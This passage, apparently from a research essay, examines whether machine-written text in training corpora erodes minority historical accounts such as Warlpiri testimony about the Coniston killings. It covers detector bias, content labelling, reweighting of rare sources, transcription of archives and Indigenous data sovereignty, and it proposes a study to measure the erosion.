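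The cut-off date determines which accounts the copy can contain. A collection of newspapers and official papers ending in 1928 would include the patrol on which Constable Murray took two prisoners but no shooting, because nobody had written about one by then. A collection of books and web pages from 2021 could include the land claim evidence and Dick Kimber's reconstruction. Neither collection could include a story that a family has only told aloud.

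A large archive can also be narrow. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% came from books in Harvard Library's collections, and the rest was mostly British. The researchers asked about major events before the model's cut-off, and its best version gave the right year and correct further details for only 6.2% of them.

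Dates can be wrong too. Some journals in the Harvard collection carried the year their series began, so later volumes passed the date filter and the model learned of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Web pages are harder to date because an owner can rewrite a page at the same address. For each text, the dataset *dendro lowbackground* therefore records a date by which it certainly existed and how many independent organisations vouch for that date, with a warning if only one does.

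For web pages, the main source of dated copies is the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves pages as they looked on a given day. Its coverage of local news is shrinking. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that major publishers began blocking it because they feared AI companies would take training data from its copies. heise online's *Fighting AI training* adds that some European media have also blocked it. Publishers who want to keep their work out of AI training may also be removing the best evidence of what people wrote before AI.

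### Labels on machine-written text

If generated pages carried reliable labels, developers could exclude them from training data without guessing which pages were generated. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a voluntary code to help companies meet legal duties that took effect on 2 August (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). According to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*, the code covers text, images and sound, and calls for machine-readable marks where technically feasible.

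The duty to label published text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An AI-drafted article on Coniston would need no visible label once an editor had approved it, even if the article left out the patrol.

Nobody has yet measured whether the rules make training corpora cleaner. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) proves, in an abstract model of learning, that data cleaning, output filtering and watermarking (hiding a detectable pattern in generated text) can help under some conditions and fail under others. An unlabelled page is also poor evidence of a human author, since many people who publish AI text have no reason to say so.

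### Removing machine-written text without labels

Without labels, a developer has to rely on detectors. The best evidence that this can work comes from Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained two small models on Wikipedia text over successive generations, mixing human and synthetic passages without telling the training program which were which. A detector estimated the probability q that each passage was machine-written, and the program then drew passages at random with weights proportional to

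(1 − q)^b

where b is at least 1. With b = 2, for example, a passage with a 10% chance of being machine-written is nine times as likely to enter the training set as one with a 70% chance.

Models trained on the whole mix got worse over nine generations, while those trained on the weighted sample did not. When the mix was half human, the weighted-sample models did slightly better than models trained only on the human passages. By the end, perplexity was between 1.5% and 26% lower than without the weighting. But the same human passages were available in every generation, and the tests measured average performance and style, not whether particular facts survived.

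Drayson and colleagues' detector was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86% on unfamiliar ones. The errors matter because they may fall mostly on unusual writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none of them as AI-written, but four simple detectors flagged nearly all. MAGE, a detector that shares its name with the dataset used to train Drayson and colleagues' detector, flagged 16.7%. After a native speaker edited the manuscripts without changing their content, it flagged 7.6%.

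*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors together misclassified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but flagged far fewer after ChatGPT had improved the word choices. A corpus filter with this fault would discard a person's own words and keep the version that a chatbot had polished. Unusual style among native speakers may also raise the risk of misclassification. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, found that an old detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums, a small but statistically significant difference.

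None of these studies tested Aboriginal English, but a hypothetical example shows how misclassifying it could reduce a minority account's share of a corpus. Suppose a corpus has 700 human and 300 generated passages on Coniston, and that 10% of the human passages and 4% of the generated ones describe the September patrol. The account's share is then 8.2%. Filtering the corpus with a detector that has Open Pangram's error rates on English web pages would raise the share to 9.3%. If the same detector wrongly removed 30% of the human passages on the patrol because many were testimony in unusual English, the share would fall to 7.1%. Filtering would reduce the account's share if the detector wrongly removed more than about 18% of those passages.

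A developer could instead filter out repetitive text, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *No Model Required* (2026) tested a filter that detects long strings of words repeated within a text. This filter preserved the variety of later models' output, while a standard filter based on a model's own probabilities made no significant difference. The paper also cites a finding that filtering for acceptable grammar can make collapse worse. Spoken testimony is often repetitive, though, so a repetition filter might remove some of it.

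### Giving rare sources more weight

Reweighting acts on the third link, the poor learning of rare facts, and on the gaps in the corpus. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, shows how much a corpus can miss. The developers noticed that a small model with access to search beat a larger one without it on short factual questions, so the answers were online. They collected the most useful pages and looked for them in their training data. The final corpus contained 35% of the pages, their filters had discarded another 24%, and they had never collected the remaining 41%.

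The developers' best classifier could recognise useful pages that a smaller one had rejected, but running it on every page would have taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time. They first used less demanding programs to discard most pages, which cut the computation more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents.

They also trained a model on repeated copies of encyclopedia pages, and it scored 59.5% on a test of facts from Wikipedia. Adding reworded versions and question-and-answer pairs raised the score by 6.9 percentage points. The gains faded with a much larger corpus, apparently because each fact made up a smaller share of it, and more passes through the data did not help. Rewording about 30% of their wider collection of factual pages restored part of the gain, about three points on another test.

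This suggests that a developer would have to keep adding reworded copies of Kimber's account as the corpus grew. The copies can be made from the original source, whereas reparative sampling depends on what earlier models still produce. But someone must first decide that Kimber's account deserves extra weight, and the method would promote a forged account of a massacre just as effectively. The Yandex developers chose pages that answered questions with one agreed answer, so their experience doesn't show how to choose between rival accounts.

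### Transcribing and translating old records

Archives hold handwritten records that no model can learn from until somebody transcribes them. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a transcription by its character error rate:

character error rate = (wrong + missing + added characters) / characters in the correct text

*Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites error rates of 5% to 7% for AI models transcribing English manuscripts of the 18th and 19th centuries. Medieval court rolls are harder. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), a program built for the task got 21% of the words wrong. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro corrected its output, the figure fell to 12%, although in one case the correction made the transcription worse. The researchers still judged all the transcriptions usable and say they save specialists a good deal of time.

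Automated transcription is much less accurate in some languages than in others. *CHURRO* (2025) scored transcriptions of handwritten pages for similarity to the correct text, with 100 as a perfect match. One combination of text-recognition software and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 on Italian and 12 on Sanskrit. One transcription in the study began halfway down a column, and someone reading only the transcription might not notice that the first half was missing.

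Work on early Estonian dictionaries suggests that language models can speed up the transcription of old texts in smaller languages, though they make many errors. In *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025), a model read the German in an old printed dictionary much better than the Estonian, where the character error rate for headwords averaged 42%. Some of these errors were text placed in the wrong field rather than misread letters, and 41% of the entries were perfect. The model also tended to replace old spellings with modern ones. Correcting its output by hand was still much faster than typing out the whole dictionary. In a separate test on a dictionary from 1648, a model gave correct meanings and modern equivalents for 81% of the headwords, so a translator would still have to check all of them to find the errors.

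How carefully a transcript needs to be checked depends on its purpose. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) tested four scholarly tasks on Greek papyri and found that one still worked with 20% of characters wrong, while another needed an error rate of 3%. A search for "Murray" can succeed in a poor transcript, but a historian who needs to know whether a witness said "twelve" or "twenty" has to go back to the page or the recording.

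### Recording testimony and organising editors

When a silence arises at the first of Trouillot's four moments, the making of sources, only new testimony can fill it. The oral citations project found that recordings alone may not reach Wikipedia, so somebody also has to compare and publish them. Kimber and researchers at the University of Newcastle spent years doing this for Coniston. A community encyclopedia can set its own rules about sources, and the new Nawat Wikipedia suggests that trained speakers can build one. But nobody has measured whether such projects change what models write.

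Organised editing is better measured. Members of Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red have helped raise the share of English Wikipedia's biographies that are about women. The project reports that the share passed 20% in December 2024. Since then it has risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, compared with more than 0.4 points a year over the previous decade. At the recent pace, reaching 30% would take almost 40 years. The latest figures come from a different counting tool, so the slowdown is approximate.

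The communication researchers Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón studied two other groups, which hold events where people write about women artists and scientists. They analysed more than 11,000 biographies, including 3,000 that people had created or edited at these events, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*. The groups added material that would otherwise have been missing, but did less to make the women easier to find within Wikipedia. Many of the events take place in libraries and museum archives, where participants can use books that are not online. Such events would suit Coniston, since some of the testimony is in print.

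This work takes time and money. Wikimedia Norge's *Gender gap* mentions a government grant of 1.4 million kroner for one phase of a project to increase the proportion of women on Wikipedia. AI could reduce the cost by comparing a university's staff list or an archive's catalogue with Wikipedia to find people who have no article. It would save less time on the writing, because Wikipedia's guideline bars AI-written articles and a person would have to check every source anyway.

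### Who decides whether a history enters a corpus

Many Indigenous people disagree with the premise behind all these measures, that an account is safer if more models learn it. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, regards information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). She argues that data should stay in Māori hands and not go to companies that "don't care about us".

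Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, has acted on a similar view. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), it turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for using the recordings, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship.

The most widely used statement of this position is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, the community as a whole should gain from the use of its data (collective benefit) and decide who may use the data and how (authority to control). Users must show how their work supports the community (responsibility), and people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage (ethics). *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) compares these with the older OCAP principles of Canada's First Nations (ownership, control, access and possession), under which communities should also hold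 the data themselves.

Under the CARE principles, permission for one use does not carry over to another. Warlpiri people who gave evidence at a land claim hearing did so to win back land. Giving it did not mean they agreed to its use in training a chatbot, even if the transcript is public.

*Guía para la gestión de información y colecciones de origen indígena* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) describes labels that communities can attach to digital material to show where it came from and what uses they allow, such as non-commercial ones. Libraries and museums can add notices that Indigenous people have an interest in a collection. But a label does not stop anyone from copying a page, and software that extracts the main text may remove the label along with the page's menus.

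Keeping the material off the open web gives stronger protection. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) describes an archive on missing and murdered Indigenous people whose keepers ask Indigenous-led groups to apply for access and explain what data they need. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports on a meeting that UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab held in September 2026. Participants proposed a larger scheme of "data commons" in which communities would set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. They also called for communities to have power over decisions from the start, and not just to be included in the data.

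When a history is missing from a training corpus, a search cannot show whether its community has withheld it or it has been erased, so only the community can say. A history is withheld if the community still holds it, has chosen not to share it and can change its mind. It has been erased if nobody holds it any more, or if the people who want others to know it cannot make it known.

Withholding an account also leaves models and their readers with the other side's version. If Warlpiri families kept back every story of the September patrol, Murray's report would go unchallenged. They could reduce this problem by publishing a short statement that they hold further testimony and where to ask about it. A model could then learn that the testimony exists without learning what it contains. However, families may disagree about what to share, and no principle settles who should decide for all of them.

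### A study that could find erosion

Tracking named accounts from one model to the next would show developers where to act, though it would not restore any of the accounts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* found that average measures can miss slower learning of rare facts, so they cannot replace this tracking.

The study would begin with a fixed list of perhaps 200 events. Each would need two documented accounts published before ChatGPT's release, and a few details found only in the rarer one. For Coniston, these could be the shootings on the September patrol and Kimber's seven encounters. Luo and colleagues took their test events from Wikipedia's timelines and kept only questions that a current model could answer, which would exclude the accounts of interest here. Regional historians and the communities concerned should choose the events instead, and leave out any account that its holders want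 to withhold.

The list also needs controls. For each event, the researchers would add an equally rare detail from the dominant account, such as the 395 miles Murray travelled. If models lost both details at the same rate, the cause would be rarity, not anything particular to minority accounts. The researchers should also include some rare falsehoods, because losing those is an improvement.

Next, the researchers would count the passages on each event in web archives from, say, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They would remove copies, calculate the share of remaining passages that contain the rare details, and read a sample to judge how many are machine-written. AI-text detectors could help estimate the total number of machine-written passages, but not determine whether a single page is machine-written.

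They would then ask successive releases of several model families an open question about the event, request differing accounts, and ask directly about the rare detail. Asking with and without search, as Yandex's developers did, would show whether a model had learned the detail or found it by searching. Models with public training data, such as Olmo, would be the most informative. Companies withdraw their older commercial models, so someone has to collect those answers while the models are available. The researchers should also keep some of the test events secret, or developers could train on the answers.

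The study would collect 600,000 answers, with 50 answers to each question from each of ten models, with and without search. *What and Whose Knowledge?* collected 1.7 million, so this is feasible. Fifty answers are too few to judge a single event. If 10% of a model's answers mention the patrol, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Over 200 events, the margin from sampling alone would be well under one point, though differences between events would widen it.

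The results could fall into four patterns, each measured against the controls:

| Share of minority accounts in the archives | Share in answers to open questions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as machine-written text grows | Falls | Evidence for erosion |
| Steady | Falls | A change in the models, such as post-training |
| Falls | Steady or rises | Newer models are making up for the loss so far |
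| Steady or rises | Steady or rises | Evidence against erosion |

If a detail disappears from a model's answers to open questions but the model still gives it when asked directly, the information is still in the model but readers are less likely to see it. Researchers should state in advance how large a decline would matter, for example a fifth of the original share over three releases. A study that finds no decline counts against erosion only if its results are precise enough to rule out a decline of that size.

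Even the first pattern would not prove that machine-written text was the cause, because historians' interests and developers' filters also change. Comparing some older models could show how much answers vary from year to year without machine-written text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve models trained on Wikipedia and news up to successive years from 2011 to 2022. These models are very small, so they may recall few rare details.

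A better test would be to train three otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text. The first would use a 2021 archive, the second a 2026 archive, and the third the 2026 archive with machine-written pages carefully removed. If the second model gave the minority accounts less often than the first, and the third recovered most of the difference, machine-written text would be the most likely cause. If the third gave them as rarely as the second, researchers would have to look for the cause in what people now write or what developers choose to collect.
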